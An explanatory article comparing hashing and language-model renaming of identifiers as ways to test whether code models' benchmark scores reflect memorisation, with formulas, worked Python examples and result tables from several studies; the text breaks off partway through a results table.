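# Masking identifiers to test code models for memorisation: hashing versus language-model rewriting

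## What masking is meant to detect, and what a lower score can mean

Masking tests whether a language model solves programming tasks by working them out or by remembering them. A researcher takes a task from a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) and consistently replaces its identifiers, the names that programmers chose for variables, functions, classes, modules and files. The program still does what it did before. The new names don't match the training data, so if the model's score falls, part of its original score may have come from memory.

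Replacement names can be opaque or natural. Opaque names, such as random strings, hashes or placeholders like `var_1`, carry no meaning. Natural names are names a programmer might have chosen, and a language model usually proposes them. Both kinds break the match with the training text, but opaque names also remove the information the original names gave about the program.

Researchers mask identifiers because they worry about contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Memorisation means producing an answer by recalling training text when the task was meant to require working it out. A model can be contaminated without having memorised anything. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and concluded that word-for-word recall generally takes repeated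 exposure to the same text, and that larger models recall more.

### How a code benchmark scores a model

SWE-bench Verified has been the standard example. Each of its tasks began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's full set of files) from before developers fixed the problem. It then edits the code without seeing the tests that will be used to check it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the rest already passed and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

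The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Many of its tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, paid for a clean-up. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, of which OpenAI kept 500.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often make several attempts and average them. With *N* tasks, *n* independent attempts at each, and *c*ᵢ successes on task *i*:

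pass@1 = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / *n*)

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified at its release in August 2024. By February 2026, the best score had risen to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Companies and researchers who build training sets copy snapshots of public code, usually recent ones, so that models learn current versions of each library. A merged fix normally stays in the code, so later snapshots normally contain the answer to the benchmark task. Issue threads and release notes are public too. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found all 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories, along with 78.9% of the reference fixes, in *The Stack v2*, a large open collection of code with a cutoff of September 2023. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) found far fewer of the tasks, 10.6%, in the training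 data of the open model StarCoder. *BenchChecker* counted a fix as present if the collected repository contained it, while *LessLeak-Bench* counted only close duplicates of benchmark samples that human annotators had confirmed.

Either figure is enough to cast doubt on a high score. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) makes the same argument about the benchmark's whole leaderboard, since every task comes from public code.

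### Three things a model can bring from training

A model may recall the exact answer to a task. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Django, a framework for building websites, queries its database even when a login attempt supplies no username. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and a fragment of its description, the model produced the same condition that Django's developers had added, in the correct file and method.

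The model may instead recall details of the repository, such as which file holds the login code, what the helper functions are called, or which version introduced a parameter. On another Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, although the issue text contained no explicit request for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that such a parameter had perhaps appeared around version 4.1. This kind of knowledge can help on any task from the same project, including future ones.

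General skill, which benchmarks are supposed to measure, also comes from training data. A model trained on thousands of functions that exit early when a value is missing can add the same kind of check to a login function that was not in its training data.

Recall of a repository is harder to call cheating, since a developer who has worked on Django for years also knows its layout. Whether it inflates a score depends on what the score is meant to predict. If a model remembers Django's layout, its score can still be a fair forecast of how well it will maintain Django, but it would be misleading as a forecast for a company's private code.

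### Other ways to look for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the benchmark's tasks and answers. This requires access to the data, but when Fu and colleagues looked at ten leading models in October 2024, they found none whose developers had fully disclosed their training data.

Token likelihood avoids that requirement. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of those probabilities:

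*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

A model should assign a higher likelihood to text from its training data than to comparable new text. Comparing likelihoods works badly for bug fixes, however. Wu and colleagues tried four versions of the method on three open models and mostly got results close to chance. Many fixes are tiny, and changing one value in one line barely changes the likelihood. Several commercial models also do not expose their probabilities.

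Wu and colleagues built a detector from the models' text output and the public history of each repository. When they removed the tasks it flagged, the success rates of the top ten leaderboard entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. However, the comparison is weakened because the remaining tasks include many whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote, and these may differ from the other tasks in more than exposure.

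Another approach is to ask a model for the answer without giving it the information needed to work it out. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models an issue's text and the repository's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The models were right 60 to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 50 to 68% on 217 mostly newer issues from the same repositories, and less than 53% on 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. The gaps remained when the researchers excluded issues that mentioned file paths or import statements.

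Liang and colleagues took the decline within the 12 repositories as a sign that the models recalled tasks, and the larger decline outside them as a sign that they recalled repositories. Recall of repositories seems to matter more here. A model that names the right file for more than half of the newer issues is probably relying more on its knowledge of the project, or on a good guess from the wording, than on a stored answer. This is less certain because some of the newer issues may also have been in the training data. In a stricter experiment in the same paper, the models received only the lines of code before each fix. They reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 11.7 to 31.6% of tasks, although a short passage can match without any recall.

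These results show that the problem was real for models from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect has to be measured again for each new generation.

The remaining option is to use held-out tasks, which a model cannot have seen in training because they are newer than its training data or because their authors withheld them. New tasks on old code only partly solve the problem, because a model could still have seen the repositories in training. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used 284 new tasks that engineers wrote for 18 public repositories, and checks on two of the three task types found no clear evidence of leaked solutions. Scores on new tasks are also hard to compare with scores on old ones, since a model may score lower simply because the new tasks are harder.

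### What the 2026 models recall

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, tested recall on a larger scale. Their benchmark, from Meta, has 186 tasks, each modelled on a public repository. The model gets a written specification and an empty folder, and must build the whole program without internet access. To look for copying, the researchers took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the model's code and calculated the share that also occurs in the original repository. Some overlap occurs by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an overlap of half the program.

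| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Success rate on tasks above 50%, minus the rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | not given |

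The other eight models never exceeded 34%. So some current models can write out large parts of a public program from memory, while others of similar ability do not. Surprisingly, the last column shows that heavy overlap barely raised the success rate. With 25 tasks in the group, 9.6 points amounts to two or three tasks, and the two groups were not matched for difficulty. The specifications and tests were also new, so a faithful copy of the original could still fail. Even so, the result suggests that visible recall does not necessarily mean an inflated score.

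OpenAI and Anthropic have responded differently. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an automated search found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce fixes or task descriptions for some problems. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Anthropic kept SWE-bench Verified and screened it. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, it used one of its Claude models to estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, and removed a task from every model's score if any model's solution was flagged. The benchmark still appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026.

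### Masking as a paired comparison

Masking offers a way around the difficulty of comparing old tasks with new ones. Every task serves as its own control: the model attempts the original and the masked version, and the bug, the required fix and the program's behaviour are the same in both. The masking drop is the score on the originals minus the score on the masked tasks. If *s*ᵢ is the success rate on original task *i* and *m*ᵢ the rate on its masked twin, then:

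masking drop = (1/*N*) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each version of 500 tasks. It solves 60 only in the original form and 30 only in the masked form. Its score drops by 30 tasks, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Chance alone flips many results, as the 30 tasks solved only in the masked form illustrate, and repeated attempts reduce this noise.

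Attributing those 6 points to memorisation assumes that the masked task is exactly as hard as the original for a model that remembers neither. In practice, the drop can have four parts.

masking drop ≈ lost recall + name cost + name-dependent grading + transformation errors

The sum is approximate because the parts interact. Some parts can be negative. For example, a language model that proposes clearer names than the original programmer's would make the task easier.

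Masking is meant to detect how much a model's score depends on recall. Familiar names work as cues, and without them the model may no longer retrieve the answer or the layout of the repository. But a lower score can also reflect a harder task, since even a solver with legitimate knowledge of the library can no longer use it as easily. The drop can also underestimate memorisation. A model may recognise a well-known program by its structure despite the new names, so an unchanged score does not rule out memorisation.

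Part of the drop in score comes from working with unfamiliar or uninformative names, and would occur without any memorisation. In a SWE-bench Verified task from the astronomy library Astropy, a function takes two inputs, `left` and `right`, and builds `cleft` and `cright` from them. The faulty line fills part of `cright` with the number 1 where it should use `right`. The paired names make the mistake easier to notice. If the four variables were called `var_1` to `var_4`, a reader would have to work out the pairing from the arithmetic. Natural replacement names should lower the score less, but they may still be rarer than the originals or slightly wrong. Token-likelihood tests that swap words for synonyms have the same problem. Fu and colleagues point out that the altered text may score lower only because the substitutes are rare words.

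Grading can also depend on names. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Some models might guess the name, but a model that remembers the fix already knows it. Changing the name to `f_83ab1c` in the masked tests would make it impossible to infer, while keeping the original name would still favour models that remember the fix. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably and found tests that enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of them. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the audit concentrated on tasks that models failed.

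Finally, the transformation can damage the task. Python programs often look up a function by a name stored as text, so a tool that renames the function but not the text breaks the program. Running the reference fix against the masked tests catches many such errors. It doesn't catch issue descriptions that still use the old names, so a task can pass this check and still have misleading instructions.

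Held-out tasks can help separate these parts. A researcher applies the same mask to tasks the model cannot have seen, where there is no stored answer to lose. The drop on those tasks estimates the other three parts, and subtracting it from the drop on public tasks gives an estimate of lost recall. This works only if names matter about equally in both sets and the code around the held-out tasks is also new to the model. The second condition is hard to meet with public code for recent models. Anthropic, for example, gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5. Experiments with known training exposure, such as one on specifications in the formal language TLA+, can measure the parts separately.

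## How hashing and language-model rewriting mask a program

The masking method affects both how much a model's score drops from losing informative names and the risk of transformation errors. Hashing and rewriting by a large language model (LLM) both start by finding every name that can safely change, but they get the new names from different sources.

One example is a short Python function that reads a list of users from a file and returns those who have logged in often enough. Its last line has a bug and should use `>=`, because the description includes users with exactly the minimum number of logins.

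```python
import json

def load_active_users(path, min_logins=3):
    """Return users with at least min_logins logins."""
    with open(path) as handle:
        users = json.load(handle)
    return [user for user in users if user["logins"] > min_logins]
```

### Hashing step by step

The masking tool first parses the code into a syntax tree, which records whether each word is a name, a keyword, or part of a string or comment. A simple search-and-replace can't tell these apart, so it would also change "users" in the docstring (the quoted description at the top of the function), where the word is ordinary English.

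The tool collects from the tree the names that the project's programmers chose: `load_active_users`, `path`, `min_logins`, `handle`, `users` and `user`. It skips Python's keywords, such as `for`, its built-in functions, such as `open`, and names from outside libraries, such as `json.load`. Renaming `json.load` would break the program unless the tool renamed the library as well, and knowing common libraries counts as general skill rather than memorisation.

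The tool then computes a new name for each identifier. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody has a practical way to calculate the input from the output. The tool joins a secret random value, called a salt, to the original name, hashes the result and keeps the first few digits:

new name = `v_` + first 8 hexadecimal digits of SHA-256(salt + original name)

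Hexadecimal digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f. The prefix is necessary because names in most programming languages can't start with a number.

All the pairs of old and new names go into one map. The tool applies it to the source code, the tests, the documentation and the task description, and renames files and modules to match. With made-up digits, the example becomes:

```python
import json

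def v_4be19c07(v_a3d25f81, v_0c7e6b92=3):
    """Return users with at least v_0c7e6b92 logins."""
    with open(v_a3d25f81) as v_e81f3d4a:
        v_57c0a2be = json.load(v_e81f3d4a)
    return [v_9d36f418 for v_9d36f418 in v_57c0a2be if v_9d36f418["logins"] > v_0c7e6b92]
```

The key `"logins"` stays because the data file uses it. The docstring's plain English also stays, so a model can still infer what the function should do.

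Next, the researcher reruns the tests to check that the same ones fail before the reference fix and pass after it, as in the original project. Once the model has submitted its own fix, the tool uses the map to restore the original names and runs the original tests on the result. The hash can't be reversed, so the tool must store either the map or the salt and the list of original names. It must also check any names the model adds, because a new variable `users` would be harmless in the masked function but would clash with the real `users` after translation. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a two-way translator throughout, so that the model sees a renamed project while its commands run on the original one.

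Most published studies of opaque names use random strings or numbered placeholders instead of hashes. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), for example, used random strings and shuffled names. A random string and a hash look much the same to a model, but hashing has the practical advantage that two people with the same tool and salt get the same masked program.

### Names that a parser cannot follow

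Some programs build names while they run, a form of reflection. Suppose a reporting class has a method `export_pdf`, and the program finds it by joining the text `"export_"` to the file type the user asked for. The full name appears only where the method is defined. If the tool hashes that name, the joined text no longer matches it. The tool can leave every name that begins with `export_` unchanged, but then part of the program stays unmasked.

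Keyword arguments cause a similar problem. If another file calls the example function with `min_logins=5`, the tool has to rename the parameter there too. This is easy when the call is written out, but harder when the program reads the argument names from a settings file and passes them all at once.

The same method name can also be defined in both the project and outside code. In Python, `record.get("id")` might call a method from the project or one from Python's own dictionaries, and the text alone doesn't show which. Java's declared types make the two easier to tell apart, but a Java method that replaces one from an outside library must keep the same name. When Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) masked 217 Java bugs for *BloomAPR*, they renamed the variables in every faulty function but could rename the function itself in only 183 cases. Inheritance and overloading, where several functions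 share a name, prevented them from renaming the other 34.

Public interfaces are the names that outside code or stored data relies on, such as a library's documented functions, its command-line options and the columns of a database. A researcher can rename a documented function if every caller is inside the benchmark and the tests and issue text change too. Names that come from outside the benchmark have to stay, and they can reveal which project it is. For example, a masked copy of Django is easy to identify if it still reads a setting named `DJANGO_SETTINGS_MODULE`. Even without such clues, a model may recognise the surrounding code and recall the original names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tries to limit this risk by choosing less exposed projects.

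### Secret salts and colliding names

Without a salt, anyone can reverse many of the hashes by guessing. Programmers reuse the same few thousand words, so a model that can run code could hash a list of common names and look for matches. Qureshi and Jiang (2025), in *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models*, hashed the original method names directly. Ma and colleagues added the current time to each name before hashing it, so the masked names differ on every run. But a time is easier to guess than a random salt, and a researcher who doesn't record it can't recreate the mask.

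A secret salt protects the mapping only until somebody publishes the masked benchmark. Later training snapshots may include the masked code, along with solutions and discussions that use the new names. After enough exposure, `v_4be19c07` could cue recall just as `load_active_users` did. A model could also learn the mapping if the original and masked versions appear side by side. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a new salt for each evaluation and keeping the masked tasks private.

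Shorter hashes save tokens but make it more likely that two names receive the same replacement. With *n* names there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the tool keeps *d* hexadecimal digits, there are 16ᵈ possible values, so each pair collides with probability 1/16ᵈ:

expected colliding pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / (2 × 16ᵈ)

A project with 5,000 names has 12,497,500 pairs of names that could collide. A six-digit hexadecimal hash has 16,777,216 possible values, so the expected number of colliding pairs is about 0.75 and the chance of at least one is 53%. An eight-digit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, which reduces the expected number to 0.003.

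Even shorter hashes are safe for very small programs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, used names of the form `var_xxxx` for Python functions of fewer than 15 lines. In a project with 5,000 names, however, four hexadecimal digits would produce about 191 colliding pairs.

A collision causes errors when both names are used in the same scope. For example, two variables in one function become one, and the program overwrites one value with the other. The program might still pass its tests. The tool prevents collisions with little extra work by checking the map for duplicates before applying it and rehashing one of the two names with an extra character.

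### Synonyms from a dictionary

Nguyen and colleagues measured how uninformative names affect people by asking 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions. These names lowered accuracy by only 1.78 percentage points, from 40.46%. But the students took about 140 seconds per question on the original code and roughly a minute longer on the altered versions. They were unlikely to have memorised the answers, so the difference seems to come from the names themselves.

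Researchers first tried to keep some of the meaning by replacing names with synonyms from a dictionary. In *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024) renamed the variables this way in a sample of 384 Python functions from 2021 and asked eight models to complete each function's last line. Three models did worse, four did better and one didn't change, with differences from −1.4 to +3.7 points. Cao, Zhang and Cheung nevertheless described renaming as lowering the scores. One point is about four functions, so chance could account for most of these differences.

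A synonym from a dictionary can misdescribe what the code does. In their example, a variable named `encoded` held a video in base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the dictionary listed `ciphered` as a synonym. The two words are close in everyday English, but base64 involves no encryption.

In *CODECLEANER*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit that combined synonym renaming with other changes, such as reordering conditions and switching naming styles. To test how closely the altered code still matched *The Stack*, the public collection on which StarCoder was trained, they measured the share of each function's characters that fell in long sequences also found there. Across 384 Python functions, applying all the suitable changes cut the average share from 87% to 22%.

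This is a large reduction in overlap, but overlap is a weak guide to what a model can recall. In one of their examples, changing three names from the `current_row` style to the `currentRow` style cut the overlap from 41% to 21%, though a model could easily match the old names to the new ones. The researchers also measured how predictable the code was to four models, using the least likely 20% of its tokens. Renaming made the functions less predictable than any other change except adding code to measure time and memory use. Neither measurement shows whether a model would have solved fewer tasks.

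In *Unseen Horizons*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured task scores on ObfusEval, a benchmark of 1,354 functions from five C projects, including the database Redis. They replaced the words inside each name, so that `addReplyNull` became `appendResponseNull`, and changed the surrounding code to match. Four models then tried to write each function from a description. The share of functions with at least one passing attempt out of five fell from 21.1% to 15.8%. The paper's headline figure, a 62.5% relative decrease, comes from changing both names and program structure on a smaller set of functions.

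These functions all changed between May and December 2023, after the training data of two of the models ended. Renaming still lowered those two models' scores by about 4 and 6 percentage points, averaged over the five projects. The models can't have memorised the final versions of the functions. Their training data may have included earlier versions or the rest of the project, or the new names may have made the task harder. Because the researchers can repeat the renaming with different words, the benchmark can remain useful after any one version is published.

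### Rewriting names with a language model

Unlike a dictionary, a language model can choose names that fit the code. The researcher gives it the function, ideally with some of the code that calls it, and asks for a new name for each identifier on the list. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, then applied its suggestions through the syntax tree. This is safer than having the model rewrite the whole function, because the model might accidentally fix the bug or add another one.

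The tool has to check the suggestions before using them. It rejects keywords, built-in functions, names already in use nearby and any name that the model has given to two different identifiers, and then asks for another. After that, the procedure is the same as for hashing: apply one map everywhere, rerun the tests and translate the answer back. The tests can't show whether a name makes sense, so a person or another model needs to review the map. A natural version of the example might look like this:

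```python
import json

def read_frequent_visitors(source, login_threshold=3):
    """Return users with at least login_threshold logins."""
    with open(source) as stream:
        visitors = json.load(stream)
    return [visitor for visitor in visitors if visitor["logins"] > login_threshold]
```

Even in this example, the renaming slightly changes the meaning. `min_logins` is a clue to the bug, because a value equal to the minimum normally counts as enough. `login_threshold` doesn't indicate whether an equal value counts, and `login_limit` would have suggested a maximum. The task can still be solved because the docstring contains "at least", but a function without a docstring might have become ambiguous.

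A rewriting model can also choose a name too close to the original. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o changed `_parseIndex` to `parseIdx`, which would barely hide the function from a model that had memorised it. A tool can reject suggestions that share too many letters or words with the old name, but if the rules are too strict, the rewriting model runs out of good alternatives and offers vague or misleading ones.

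The suggestions can vary between runs, even with the same prompt. One set may happen to be clearer than another, so a single set gives an uncertain estimate of the masking drop. Researchers can save each map so that others can repeat the test exactly, and can use several maps to see how much the score depends on which one is used.

Using the model under test to write the replacement names creates another problem. It will tend to choose names to which it assigns high probability, which may make the masked task easier for it than for other models. If it has memorised the project, it may reproduce names from a later version or from a copy published under a different title. Using a different company's model reduces this risk, although models trained on similar code may favour similar names. Qureshi and Jiang used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the names and then tested GPT-4o, which comes from the same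 developer.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*, gave the language model a larger role. Their system always starts by renaming functions and variables, and then chooses from 26 kinds of change, including rewritten conditions and extra loops that never run. For each change, the prompt contains:

- a role, such as an expert in the programming language;
- the code to alter, the rules for altering it and a template, sometimes with an example;
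- the rest of the code and the place where the altered function starts;
- an instruction to return the result in a fixed format.

The system compiles the new code or checks its syntax, then uses three other models to check whether it still does the same thing. At least two must agree that it does. The researchers also read all the altered code themselves and replaced any that behaved differently. Each change cost about $0.20, so the maximum of 15 rounds would have cost about $3 per file.

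StarCoder's accuracy fell by an average of 24.67 percentage points, or 74 tasks, when 300 completion tasks from 100 files in its training data were altered. In an earlier trial with 52 altered samples, each with only one kind of change, it still got 94.3% of the tasks right. The larger drop therefore reflects several rounds of renaming and restructuring together. The test didn't include unfamiliar code for comparison, so it can't show how much of the drop was due to memorisation.

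### What each mask removes

The table compares hashing with the simpler form of LLM-based rewriting, where the model supplies only names.

| Property | Hashing | LLM-based rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings removed | Every name in the map | Most names, though some may stay close to the originals |
| Meaning kept | None from the names themselves | Most of it, with some loss or error |
| Structure kept | Yes | Yes |
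| Token length | Usually longer, because random digits split into several tokens | Usually close to the original |
| Reproducibility | Exact with the same tool and salt | Exact only with a saved map |
| Cost | Almost nothing to compute | At least one model call per task, plus review |

Name length matters most in large projects. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so longer names leave less room for the rest of the code. They also give the model more characters to copy correctly. Either effect could further reduce the model's performance on hashed code.

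### What running both masks can show

A researcher who runs only one mask can't tell whether a model's score fell because the exact names were gone or because the information in them was gone. Running both masks on the same tasks helps to separate these causes. The drop from the original score to the score with natural replacement names reflects the loss of the exact strings, and any further drop with opaque names reflects the loss of meaning.

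These invented scores show how the calculation works:

| Invented example | Original names | Natural names | Opaque names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 62% | 55% | 43% |
| Held-out tasks | 50% | 48% | 37% |

On the public tasks, the model loses 7 points when familiar names are removed and another 12 when the names are no longer informative. With hashing alone, the researcher would have seen a 19-point drop and might have attributed all of it to memorisation.

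The held-out tasks give a better estimate. The model loses 2 points on them under natural names, so about 5 of the 7 points it loses on the public tasks may be due to recall. Opaque names lower the score by a further 11 points on the held-out tasks and 12 on the public ones, so nearly all of that further drop is probably due to the names being less informative.

This reading depends on the natural names being different enough from the originals to break recall but good enough to preserve the meaning. These aims conflict because *When Names Disappear* (2025) proposes that familiar names trigger memorised outputs, and a close synonym may do the same. Some recall would then survive under natural names and disappear only under opaque ones, and the researcher would mistake the resulting drop in performance for an effect of lost meaning. Poor natural names cause the opposite error by making the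 task harder, which inflates the drop that the researcher attributes to the loss of exact strings.

The result also depends on the task. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that names strongly affected models on four code-comprehension tasks. In a separate test on inferring the types of values, where the nearby code was enough to determine the answer, the effects were smaller and went in both directions. A small gap between the masks may therefore mean only that the code was easy to follow without names, and researchers can't assume that a gap measured on one benchmark will hold on another.

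Both masks must cover the same identifiers and cause similar numbers of errors. If the natural mask leaves a class name unchanged and the hash replaces it, the comparison mixes the effect of how names are replaced with the effect of which names are replaced.

### Two studies with real hashes

Two studies, one by Qureshi and Jiang and the other by Ma and colleagues, each applied both a literal hash and LLM-based rewriting to the same tasks. Qureshi and Jiang asked models to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. A test counted as a success if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the fixed one. The bugs came from two collections of Java projects, Defects4J and the smaller GHRB. Qureshi and Jiang masked only the names of the methods that developers had changed to fix each bug.

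| Model and collection | Original names | Natural names | Hashed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, Defects4J | 24.1% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 36.5% | 21.7% | 22.4% |
| StarCoder, GHRB | 16.1% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, GHRB | 32.3% | 12.9% | 9.7% |

On Defects4J, natural names alone account for 13.4 of the 17.2 points that StarCoder lost. GPT-4o did slightly better with hashes than with natural names. The GHRB percentages are based on only 31 bugs, so the gap between the masks there is only one or two bugs. If taken at face value, the Defects4J results suggest that both models relied much more on exact names than on meaning.

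A mismatch between the reports and the masked code is a simpler possible explanation. About 64% of the Defects4J reports mention a method that the fix changed, and the model writes its test from the report. Qureshi and Jiang describe replacing the names in the code base. If the reports kept the old names, a model that followed them would have called methods that no longer existed, and the test would not have compiled. Both masks would then have caused a similar large drop without any loss of recall. When the reports were reworded but kept the original method names, GPT-4o's score fell only from 36.5% to 35.5%.

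Ma and colleagues studied bug fixing, where the model could see the faulty function. They tested two repair systems, each with six models, and counted a fix as plausible if it passed all available tests. On the original 217 bugs, success rates ranged from 53.92% to 82.95%. They fell to 28.11–55.76% with natural names and 21.66–57.60% with hashes.

Removing the meaning as well as the exact names lowered the bottom of the range but not the top. This may be partly because the natural names were not always good. Ma and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to suggest names that were misleading or inconsistent with the original, and a wrong name can be worse than a meaningless one. The masks also covered only the faulty function and its variables. File names such as `JsonPointer.java` stayed, so a model could still recognise the project.

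The models had probably seen these bugs before. The projects were in the training data of StarCoder2, one of the six models, and the other five could describe or complete fixes from small fragments of code. Even so, the models' fixes were identical to the developers' for no more than 23.04% of the original bugs, so most successful fixes were not word-for-word copies. Neither study applied its masks to held-out tasks, so neither measured how much performance drops from losing informative names alone.

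## Placeholder, ambiguous, borrowed and misleading names on the same programs

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues gave the same Python programs four different sets of names and asked models to summarise the code and predict its output. They also tested whether the original names prompted models to repeat remembered answers.

### Four kinds of replacement

The table applies the four renamings to two names from the earlier example function. The medical terms come from Le and colleagues, and the other replacements are made up in the same style.

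| Renaming | Rule | `load_active_users` | `min_logins` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-labelled placeholder | State the role and add a number | `method1` | `var1` |
| Visually ambiguous string | Combine characters that look alike | `lI1lI1Il` | `lIl1I1lI` |
| Borrowed term | Take a word from an unrelated field | `adrenaline_fd` | `glucagon_d6` |
| Misleading name | Suggest something the code doesn't do | `delete_old_files` | `max_price` |

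Placeholders still show whether a name belongs to a class, a method or a variable, and their numbers distinguish one from another. Ambiguous strings carry no information and are easy to confuse with one another. Borrowed terms are easy to tell apart but have nothing to do with the program. Misleading names add false information, as when a function that adds numbers is named `compute_max`.

Placeholders and ambiguous strings are opaque names. Borrowed and misleading names use real words, but a programmer would be unlikely to choose them for this code, so they aren't natural names either. Without natural names for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of losing the exact strings from the effect of losing their meaning.

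The programs came from two benchmarks. ClassEval consists of Python classes, such as a Minesweeper game, that use descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems, and these solutions rely on short names such as `a` and `n`. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

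### Summarising code

Each model summarised the programs both with their original names and with replacement names. GPT-4o then scored each summary against a reference from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. The scores for the renamed programs combine the different kinds of replacement.

| Summaries of | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
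|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Memorisation isn't needed to explain the large falls on ClassEval. A summary should explain what a program is for, and the names often contain that information. With names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. After renaming, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. That description may be accurate, but it loses marks because it doesn't mention Minesweeper. A human reader who had never seen the class would also find its purpose harder to identify without the original names.

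The names in LiveCodeBench programs carried less information. For example, one function compares characters at opposite ends of a string and replaces both with whichever comes first in the alphabet. The models could tell from these steps that it builds a palindrome, whatever its variables were called. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.7 points higher after renaming, but this gain is too small to interpret.

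### Predicting a program's output

In output prediction, the model reads a program and an input and must state the result. *CodeCrash* (2025), which also renames LiveCodeBench programs, includes a function `minimumCost` that takes a string of zeros and ones. Wherever two neighbouring characters differ, the function adds the distance from that point to the nearer end of the string. The input `'0011'` gives 2, and the answer is the same after renaming, when the call becomes `f(Var_1='0011')`.

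The code and the input contain everything needed to find the answer, so a model that traces each step correctly should get the same result whatever the names are. If accuracy falls when the names change, the explanation must be different from the one for summaries. The model may have remembered the answer, or it may have used the names legitimately. For example, `minimumCost` suggests what the function calculates, which gives the model a way to check its work. Clear names also make it easier to keep track of several variables during a long calculation.

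Le and colleagues kept only programs with many branches and loops, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They asked the models to work step by step and averaged five runs. The tables give pass@1, and the last row is the average drop from the original score.

**ClassEval**

| Model | Original | Placeholder | Ambiguous | Borrowed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
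| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| Average drop, in points | – | 3.7 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

**LiveCodeBench**

| Model | Original | Placeholder | Ambiguous | Borrowed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
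| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
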